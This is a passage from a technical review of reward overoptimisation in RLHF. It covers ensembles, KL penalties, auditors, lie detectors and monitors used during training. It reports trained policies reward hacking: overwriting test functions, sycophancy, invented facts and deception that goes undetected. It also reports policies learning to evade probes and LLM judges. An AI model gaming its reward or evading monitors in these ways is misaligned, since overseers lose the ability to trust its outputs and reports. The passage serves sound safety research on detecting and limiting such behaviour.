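Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the reward models in an ensemble are independent. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model with ensembles whose members each had a different one. The preference labels came from people.

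The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data but often disagreed about which output was best. The 3-billion-parameter models for summarisation had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% of the time if they didn't. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, particularly with a light KL penalty.

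Separate pretraining made ensembles more effective. Eisenstein and colleagues used single reward models and ensembles to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger T5 reward model to compare the picks with the starting policy's summaries. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. They also used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy at each of several KL weights. At the lowest weights, where policies drifted furthest, the larger model's score often fell with single reward models. With separately pretrained ensembles, it fell only when the members were the smallest size.

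Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because every member rewarded some of the same changes in the policy's outputs. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. In a summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

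Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in their training data, but underestimate it far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement among the members can therefore expose errors on fairly familiar outputs, while the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving to unfamiliar ones, where agreement is weaker evidence that the reward is accurate.

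### How the best penalty depends on the reward model

The same study tested combinations of penalty strength and reward model quality. The table gives the average score from the larger T5 model on the dialogue task. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five separately pretrained reward models.

| KL weight | One 220M model | Ensemble of 220M models | One 3B model | Ensemble of 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
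| 0.01 | – | – | 2.25 | **2.65** |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | **2.32** | 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | **1.75** | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | **1.43** | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The best KL penalty weight, in bold, falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as the reward model improves. With a weight of 0.3, replacing the worst reward model with the best gains only 0.12 points, because the policy can't move far enough to benefit. With a weight of 0.025, the same replacement gains 2.9 points. Developers who improve the reward model but keep the old weight can therefore miss most of the benefit. Switching from one 220M model to an ensemble raises the score by less than 0.1 at the old best weight, but by 0.32 if developers also halve the weight.

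The size of the reward models mattered more than their number. With each at its best KL penalty weight, a single 3B model did much better than an ensemble of five 220M models. The experiment had no run without a penalty, so it doesn't show how the ensembles would have done alone.

Reducing the KL penalty is dangerous if all the reward models share an error. Suppose they all score a hack 2 points above a good answer, as in the earlier table, and the reference policy produces the hack once for every million good answers. With β = 0.2, the KL optimum multiplies the odds of the hack by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so hacks make up about 2% of hacks and good answers combined. With β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, and hacks make up 99.8%.

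### Cheaper ensembles and a contrary result

Five full reward models take a lot of memory and computing time. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three scoring layers to a single shared language model and used the lowest of the three scores. With a policy and proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this method matched the gold scores achieved with three separate reward models.

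This is surprising given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, since scoring layers that share a model should make many of the same mistakes. The gold model may have shared those mistakes too. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which more diverse ensembles protected better against reward hacking than separate scoring layers did. Those ensembles were built with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters.

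Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that ensembles can do worse than a single reward model. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy without a KL penalty and measured its improvement with a separate, larger reward model. The table gives the highest score each method reached during training, averaged over five runs.

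| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, mean scoring | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted scoring | 1.00 |
| Optimising the worst plausible reward | 0.79 |
| Limiting the worst plausible regret | 1.43 |

Comparing peaks may partly explain the difference from Coste and colleagues' results. A peak is how well a method would perform if developers stopped training at exactly the right moment. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, much of an ensemble's benefit came from preventing the decline after the peak. Stopping at the peak makes that protection unnecessary, but the ensemble's caution still reduces performance. The experiment that compared peaks also had no KL penalty, so it doesn't contradict the finding that an ensemble and a light penalty work well together.

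The most successful method uses KL divergence to estimate how wrong the reward model might be, without penalising drift from the reference policy itself. It defines a range of plausible true rewards around the proxy, which widens as the policy drifts. It then aims to limit *regret*, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same plausible reward. In practice, it adds a bonus to outputs that score highly but that the policy rarely produces, in case one of them is the best. A version with a cruder bonus reached only 1.17.

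### Retraining the reward model each round

An ensemble's members all learn from the same preferences, which may not cover the outputs that the policy produces later. In *iterated* reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. The reward model therefore learns about the kinds of output that the policy now produces.

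In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of this process with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million and a gold model of 7 billion. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They compared the options for three design choices, running most configurations eight times.

| Design choice | Options | Most effective |
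|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Everything pooled |
| Reward model | Latest only, an ensemble of all rounds' models, or an average of their parameters | Little difference |
| Starting policy | Original policy, last round's policy, or a blend | Original policy |

Pooling all the preference data gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but training the reward model takes longer each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences with all three ways of handling the data, as long as each round started from the original policy.

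Ensembles of reward models from different rounds didn't beat the latest reward model alone. But with larger reward models (160 million parameters), ensembles improved a lot and came close to the results of pooling the data. An older reward model may add little to an ensemble if it wasn't trained on outputs like those the policy now produces.

Every run used a KL weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight that worked with Coste and colleagues' ensembles. At a KL divergence of 200, this penalty subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward. That barely restrains the policy, so the policy was limited mostly by the number of steps and the choice of starting policy.

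Restarting each round from the original policy further limits optimisation because drift and exploits can't build up from round to round. The policy has only 6,000 steps to move away in each round, and the better reward model can guide it in a different direction from the start. A policy that continues from the previous round produces less varied outputs, so it is less likely to try alternatives that the new reward model would score higher. When rounds continued from the last policy, with sampled preference data, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the last policy with its own starting point led to steady improvement on average, but did not recover the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

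This seems to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' finding that it helps to reset the reference policy by moving it forward. In their experiments, keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty in stages worked better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets. They suggest that a reset holds the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate. If so, continuing from the last policy helps when that policy is still good but does harm when it has already learned to exploit the reward model.

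The gains shrank after the third round, and every design still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth. Average proxy and gold scores had moved closer together, but their distributions still diverged at high KL divergences in every round. Better data reduced the need for a limit on optimisation but did not remove it.

### Adding an auditor

Developers can also correct the reward without retraining the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an *auditor*, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. To supply it with exploits, they trained a second language model, the *hacker*, to earn high rewards while evading the auditor, and updated the auditor as the hacker improved. They then froze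 the auditor and trained an ordinary policy, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05, on

gated reward = R × A^γ

where R is the proxy reward and γ sets how severe the auditor is. The auditor gave genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, responses with those probabilities would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The formula works as intended only for positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero would favour the exploit.

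The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger policy than those in the ensemble studies above. The sycophancy rate is how often the model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer. Code gaming means exploiting the visible tests, and the last column gives the share of problems solved on hidden tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
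| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble, mean scoring | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor with KL penalty | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced both hacking and usefulness. With the auditor, hacking fell further and nearly all the usefulness remained. The auditor also did better than a reward model retrained on the same hacker's outputs, so its advantage came from more than the extra examples.

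Two further experiments help separate the auditor's effect from the penalty's. In the first, Beigi and colleagues raised γ from zero, where the auditor has no influence and only the reward model and KL penalty remain. Hacking fell and usefulness rose until γ reached 2 or 3, depending on the task, when the auditor began to suppress too many genuine responses. The second experiment varied the auditor's accuracy. An auditor trained on randomly chosen negative examples could tell a genuine response from an exploit only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the policy's sycophancy rate was 49.2%. With the full method, the auditor was right 82% of the time and the sycophancy rate was 36.4%.

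Adding the auditor therefore improves a lot on a KL penalty alone. Beigi and colleagues never trained an audited policy without the penalty, so we don't know whether the penalty helps when the auditor is present.

One result suggests keeping the KL penalty because its protection, though modest, doesn't require earlier examples of the hack. An auditor trained only on sycophancy lowered the rate of code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming lowered it to 19.6%. In the main experiments, a KL penalty without any auditor lowered code gaming to between 42% and 48%, depending on the model. The auditor and penalty together therefore did no better than a penalty alone against a kind of hack the auditor hadn't been trained on.

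### Do these results carry over to human judgement?

These experiments measured success with models or automatic tests. The comparisons between methods probably carry over to human judgement better than any claim that a method eliminated overoptimisation.

Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with two evaluators. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on that data. Ensembles ranked above single reward models under both evaluators. But PaLM 2's evaluations showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with lower win rates for policies that had drifted further. This fits the concern that a gold model misses any error it shares with the proxy.

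The same concern applies to Coste and colleagues' experiment, because one gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results. Flipping a quarter of the labels makes the data noisier, but random flips mostly cancel out over many examples, while human annotators' systematic preferences don't.

A high gold score also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Coste and colleagues asked the policy trained with uncertainty-weighted scoring for the airport closest to Seattle. It placed Seattle-Tacoma about 70 miles east of the city, when the airport is about 14 miles south. One answer from a small model is weak evidence about reward hacking, but an average score can hide errors like this.

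An imperfect evaluator can also make an ensemble look worse than it is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that an evaluator's own random errors look exactly like an error shared by every member of the ensemble. Researchers can address this by using two evaluators whose errors are independent. Errors that the reward models share show up against both evaluators, while each evaluator's own errors cancel out when researchers compare the two sets of results. This works best when the evaluators use different methods, such as an exact test and a separate judge, since two similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

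## What happens when a detector's verdict is part of the training signal?

When developers lower the reward of every output that a detector flags, the policy can increase its reward by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Experiments have found both outcomes. Which one occurs depends on how many bad outputs the detector catches, how much a flag lowers the reward, how often honest attempts succeed, and how far the policy can drift.

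### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the accuracy of a detector and the weight of a KL penalty. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background information.

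The experiment imitates a developer with cheap and expensive annotators. Cheap annotators prefer a lie if they don't notice it. Expensive annotators always notice, but the developer can't afford to have them read everything. The developer has them label 5% of the examples and uses those labels to train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The expensive annotators then review only the answers that the detector flags.

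Cundy and Gleave simulated the annotators' choices with fixed rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lie beats the truth 73% of the time if it is undetected and about 12% of the time if it is detected, though the paper gives the second figure as 5%.

These rewards favour honesty unless the policy can find lies that the detector tends to miss. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, then

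average reward of a lie = 2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

The average reward for a lie is below the reward for the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. With a detector that catches 68%, the average lie earns about −0.04. A policy that mostly lies against such a detector must have learned which lies the detector misses.

### Fixed answers and new answers

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels with two algorithms. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples several new answers to each prompt from the policy and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Cundy and Gleave computed the scores with a reward model trained on the same labels and subtracted a KL penalty.

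With GRPO and a KL weight of 0.1, how often the policy lied changed sharply with the detector's accuracy. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the policy usually lied more than 85% of the time, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. One policy trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies gave deceptive answers 93% of the time, compared with 8% for a detector that caught 95%.

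With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates and rose only gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A GRPO policy tries several answers to the same question and learns which score well. DPO has only one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to learn what separates a detected lie from an undetected one. Training on fixed answers therefore limits optimisation, but it gives up the better results that GRPO-style methods usually achieve.

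### How accuracy and the KL penalty interact

The researchers then varied the KL weight at two detector settings. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, the outcome depended largely on the KL weight. At weights below 0.05, about 90% of the policy's answers were lies that the detector missed. As the weight increased, deception fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 91% of lies, changing the weight made much less difference.

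The reward model may explain this. If the detector misses only 9% of lies, the training data contain few lies with high rewards, and the reward model hardly learns to recognise them. The policy then has little to exploit, even if it can drift far from its starting point. If the detector misses a third of lies, the training data contain many such lies, and the reward model passes the detector's errors on to the policy.

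A better reward model made this problem worse. Cundy and Gleave trained another reward model directly on the reward values in the table, which are less noisy than preferences. With it, the detector had to catch a larger share of lies before the policy became honest. Better reward models had fewer errors to exploit in the ensemble experiments, but here the labels themselves contained the error, so a more accurate reward model reproduced it more faithfully.

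The benefit of the KL penalty also depended on the reference policy from which training started. The penalty itself doesn't distinguish lies from truth, which is why Moya and colleagues added audits, but the reference policy here seldom lied. It was a chat model already trained for honesty and then fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

The experiment also had no measure of how good the honest answers were. Very weak penalties led to repetitive answers that followed a template, so some regularisation clearly helped. But a strong penalty might also have stopped the policy from learning anything useful, and the results can't show how much it reduced the quality of the answers. Cundy and Gleave add that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower KL weights, so a penalty strong enough to keep a policy honest may not be practical for them.

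False positives can matter too. To save money, developers could treat every flag as correct instead of sending flagged answers to expensive annotators. For 60,000 pairs of answers and a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers, this would save 48,600 reviews. In preliminary runs, skipping the reviews gave similar results when the detector caught between 50% and 90% of lies. Above 90%, deception rose again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the more sensitive detector wrongly flagged so many truthful answers that the labels revealed more about how the detector worked.

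### Real monitors and random errors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied detectors, which they call monitors, on tasks where they could also measure performance. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments.

| Environment | Intended task | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve medium and hard programming problems | Overwrite the function that runs the tests |
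| Medical chat | Give advice consistent with a physician's answer | Agree with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed and readable paragraph | Invent facts to add detail |

Each experiment used GRPO with a KL weight of 0.001 and ran with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, a run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the policy's answers degenerated until it solved fewer than half as many problems as the original model.

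The researchers trained their probe, a small network that reads the policy's activations, on deception data unrelated to the coding task. They gave their LLM judge a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. Before the policy's training began, the probe classified about 76% of coding outputs correctly and the judge about 86%. During training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flagged an output, but in most runs the policy still learned to hack, and policies learned to evade both the probe and the judge.

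For comparison, they built simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. This supports the earlier point that random errors do less harm than errors a policy can learn to trigger.

More capable judges were harder to escape, even though all four judges tested had similar accuracy before training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. But policies that escaped one judge also partly escaped the others. In three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

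### When does hacking still pay?

Even if a monitor's errors are random, training can favour hacking if the penalty is too small. In the coding environment, an output earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3.0 for passing the tests. The penalty for a flag was also 3.0. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and that 35% of honest attempts solve the problem, which was roughly the rate when hacking began to spread. Then

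average reward of a hack = 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

average reward of an honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

When the penalty equals the reward for passing, the earlier condition for honest work to pay better gains a term f, the share of honest attempts wrongly flagged:

p > 1 − d + f

As before, p is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and d is the share of hacks caught. False positives penalise honest attempts, so honest work needs a higher success rate. The table applies this to monitors with random errors.

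| Monitor accuracy | Hack | Honest attempt, 35% solved | Success rate at which honest work pays equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 | 100% |

The averages hide large differences between problems. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so it reinforces hacking on any problem where hacks earn more than honest attempts. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier benchmark on the coding task, describes a run that failed for this reason. Hacks earned 0.8 on average, while most honest attempts at hard problems failed and earned 0.5, so training reinforced the hacks even though the simulated monitor was right about 90% of the time.

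The penalty would have to exceed 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3, to bring the average reward of a hack below 0.5. The benchmark's suggested penalty of 4.0 would lower the average to −0.10. However, a larger penalty also applies to honest answers that the monitor wrongly flags, which can hinder learning.

### Penalties and screening

Developers can screen out flagged outputs instead of penalising them. *Steering RL Training* compared the two methods using several monitors and three seeds per setting. Without a monitor, the trained model hacked 79% of test problems. With perfect labels, a penalty reduced this to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, screening did less harm to the model's coding ability, leaving test scores 2.3 percentage points higher than a penalty did.

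Penalising code that was wrongly flagged discourages good code. Screening it out of the batch avoids that harm but wastes the output. If a monitor flags more than half of a batch, the few hacks it misses can make up much of what remains and may dominate the update.

In the later study, Wong and colleagues ran more seeds and found a bigger weakness in screening, which failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. The labels' definition of a hack was too narrow for screening, because it covered only outputs that overwrote the tests and also failed the real ones. Outputs that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data, and rewarding them reinforced the habit of overwriting tests.

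With probes, screening had one clear advantage over penalties, because policies didn't learn to change their internal activations to evade the probe. They still hacked by exploiting errors that the probe had from the start. Screening had no such advantage with LLM judges. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, policies couldn't evade the detector by changing their activations, because it read the activations of the original model, which training couldn't change.

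### Too weak or too dominant

Wong and colleagues also measured how much the monitor contributed to the training signal by dividing the average size of its penalty by the size of the other rewards over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. They varied this ratio by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and whether the penalty was fixed or proportional to the monitor's score.

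More dominant monitors suppressed hacking better, with a correlation of −0.65 between dominance and the share of runs that hacked. When penalties were light or rare, policies hacked and were occasionally penalised. But with probes, policies were also more likely to learn to evade a dominant monitor, although this correlation was weaker, at −0.24. In 40% of runs with a proportional penalty of up to twice the reward for a correct answer, the policy stopped trying to solve the problems and produced useless answers that the monitor seldom flagged.

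Training can also damage a monitor without any visible hacking. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never hacked, so developers who looked only at its outputs would have seen a complete success. The researchers then tested the probe on hacks from other runs, using the trained policy's activations. It caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training.

A much heavier penalty worked well with a better detector. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with

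reward = 1 if the visible tests pass, 0 otherwise − λ × detector score

The detector score runs from 0 to 1. The table gives results on new problems for one set of 16 runs per setting.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating, as a share of passing solutions | Honest passes, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

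A weight of 0.5 had almost no effect. A cheating solution that the detector scored at 1 still received a reward of 0.5, while an honest failure received 0. A weight of 10 nearly eliminated cheating and more than tripled the rate of honest passes. In a separate set of runs, a weight of 2 did about as well.

The detector's quality probably explains why such a heavy penalty did not ruin training. Jiang and colleagues trained it on more than 130,000 labelled attempts at the same kind of task. On new problems, it ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one about 98% of the time, so most of the penalty fell on cheating. Wong and colleagues' original probe caught only about half of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of other outputs. The experiments also differ in length and in how they encouraged hacking. The prompts in *HACKTRACE* told the model to pass the tests by any means.

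Jiang and colleagues also tried a detector based on word frequencies, which initially ranked pairs correctly about 95% of the time. When they used it as a penalty with the same weight of 10, the policy learned to evade it. By step 240, the detector usually ranked cheating solutions below honest ones, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. A detector based on the policy's activations still flagged 96% of the cheating; this detector was not used in that run's reward.

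### Easier tasks

If honest work needs a minimum success rate to compete with hacking, easier problems should help. Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the difficult coding problems with easier ones. The starting policy solved an average of 20% of the original set, 38% of a medium set and 49% of an easy set, all of the same size.

Without a monitor, every run on the hard set learned to hack, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Monitored runs followed the same pattern. Doubling the length of the easy runs barely changed the rate of hacking, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. Policies trained on the easy set also did about 4 percentage points better on the same test problems.

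Even on the easy set, the policy hacked in most unmonitored runs. This is unsurprising, since an undetected hack succeeds on every problem. But easier problems let the policy find correct answers often enough for training to reinforce them, so preventing hacking depends less on the monitor.

### Applying the lessons

Wong and colleagues then combined several changes in the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced the hardest training tasks with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, when the monitor was a probe, switched from penalties to screening. The table shows how much these monitors reduced hacking compared with training without a monitor.

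| Environment | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | About 9 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level reached by training without the loophole. The probe wrongly flagged 48% of good answers in tests before training, but screening outputs with it lowered the model's medical performance by only 1.2 points. Many false positives seem to do little harm when enough good answers remain after screening.

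The biography results were more mixed. The improved judge stopped the policy from filling its paragraphs with false details, but only 32% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 49% after training without the loophole. The probe caught 68% of hacks in its tests before training but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The benefits of easier tasks and screening did not carry over to this environment, where they slightly worsened the probe's results. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without reducing performance.

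Their study used a KL weight of 0.001 in every run, so it can't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped. At that weight, a reward difference of 3 multiplies the odds of a hack by e³⁰⁰⁰ in the optimal policy under the KL penalty, so the penalty effectively sets no limit. The number of training steps probably restricted drift more. Cundy and Gleave's policies also became deceptive at low KL weights, with a detector that caught about 68% of lies. The comparison is rough because the rewards and tasks differ, but it suggests that monitors like these are worth testing with a stronger penalty.

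### What a penalty needs to know

Penalising hacks may not require measuring the true reward. In the Countdown-Code environment, every hack tampers with one of the two files. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a program can detect this by comparing the returned files with the originals, without checking any arithmetic. They tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning had made it prone to hacking. A hack earned 1 minus the penalty.

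All three penalties kept hacking below 20% while the true reward kept improving, and larger penalties worked better. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version reduced the true reward to zero. Penalties also reduced cheating on other tasks. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems.

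These penalties were no larger than those that failed in *HACKTRACE*. Task difficulty may explain the different results. If the detector catches every hack and the penalty is 0.5, honest work yields a higher expected reward than hacking only when it succeeds more than half the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could reach a true reward of about 0.78 on Countdown-Code, whereas the honest pass rate in *HACKTRACE* never rose above about a third.

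Khalifa and colleagues compare the information that each approach requires:

| Approach | Information needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hacks from the fine-tuning examples | Whether each answer is correct | Once, before training |
| Penalising hacks | Whether the model tampered with a file | On every output during training |
| Training on the true reward | Whether each answer is correct | On every output during training |

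Removing the hacks from the examples gave the best result, with almost no hacking and the highest true reward. The researchers recommend this when developers have the resources to check the examples once, and a penalty when they don't. But clean examples only avoid teaching the model to hack, and some models learn to hack without any fine-tuning.

### Detectors with a blind spot

The file comparison works so well because it detects every kind of hack in that environment. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same environment with a monitor that caught every hack of one kind and none of the others. They started with a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that hacked 4.7% of the time.

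Penalising flagged outputs made the policy stop using the detectable hack completely. It then learned another kind of hack, which the monitor missed, and used it in about 26% of its outputs. A developer who relied on this monitor would therefore have concluded that the policy never hacked. Larger and smaller penalties had much the same effect, because the penalty never applies to an undetected hack.

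Ward and colleagues propose using the detector's verdict to choose which parameters to update, without changing the reward. Their method freezes the model's original parameters and adds two new sets, called "retain" and "forget". Unflagged outputs update both sets, while flagged outputs update only the forget set. After training, developers delete the forget set, which should remove much of what the model learned from flagged outputs. The method also trains the retain set separately on tasks that offer no opportunity to hack, so that the model works well without the forget set.

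During training, the policy used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its outputs. After the researchers deleted the forget set, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they used the same design without separating flagged outputs, about 22% of outputs were still hacks. The undetectable hacks never became common, probably because the detectable one kept earning full reward, so the policy gained nothing by switching.

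The method therefore depends on the monitor catching a hack that the policy readily finds, and on developers having related tasks without loopholes. In six smaller environments, Ward and colleagues had no separate safe tasks, so they trained the retain set on the original tasks with a penalty for flagged outputs. This meant the monitor's verdict still affected part of the reward, but the policies avoided the undetected hacks that an ordinary penalty had encouraged.

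## Can a second evaluator decide when optimisation should stop?

When a detector's verdict lowers the reward, training can teach the policy to evade the detector. Developers can avoid this by training on the proxy alone and using the detector only to decide when to stop. A second evaluator in this role scores the results at intervals, and developers stop training, or return to an earlier version, when its scores fall. Developers can then base the decision on measured scores instead of an assumed limit on the proxy's error, which Karwowski and colleagues' geometric stopping rule relied on.

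### Why a plateau in the proxy is a poor signal

It would be cheaper to stop when the proxy reward levels off. Wahi warns that the true reward may start falling long before then, and gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy has five possible outputs:

| Output | Share of the reference policy's outputs | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
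| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The proxy is nearly right about the common outputs and badly overrates the two rare ones. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The true reward peaks at n = 8, while the proxy is still rising. A developer who stopped once doubling n added less than 0.02 to the proxy would stop at n = 512, where the true reward is lower than for a single draw.

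A second evaluator can help even if it is imperfect. Suppose it overrates output d as much as the proxy does but scores the others correctly. The average score it gives peaks at n = 15, where the true reward is 0.64, close to the best possible 0.68. If it also overrated e, its average score would never fall, so it would not show when to stop.

Wahi also considers a proxy that overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all outputs. Choosing whichever of just two outputs has the higher proxy score raises that score from 0.75 to 0.85 but cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. In this case it is best not to optimise at all, but the proxy score alone gives no sign of this.

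### Selecting with a detector and training against it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) uses an analogy to explain why it matters that the detector is not used in training. If you ask people to translate a phrase into French, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you put up a poster offering £1 million to the first person who can do it, people who don't speak French will look up the translation, because the reward gives them a reason to pass the same test by other means.

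However, selection can only choose among the models or checkpoints that training has already produced. MacDermott accepts the objection that a weak detector helps little when good models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Similarly, if a policy hacks at every checkpoint, no stopping rule can find a good checkpoint.

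Some signals may also be more useful in the reward than held out of training. A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should decide case by case whether to train on a signal, because the signals they leave out determine how well they can measure the result.

### Tuning selection among sampled outputs

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how to choose the strength of selection when the model is fixed. They consider methods with a setting, such as n in best-of-n, that raises the average proxy reward and the KL divergence as it increases. *Inference-time reward hacking* occurs if, above some value of the setting, the true reward falls while the average proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. They call this value the *hacking threshold*.

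Their main theorem is that the true reward changes direction at most once as the setting increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the theorem holds, any peak that developers find is the only one.

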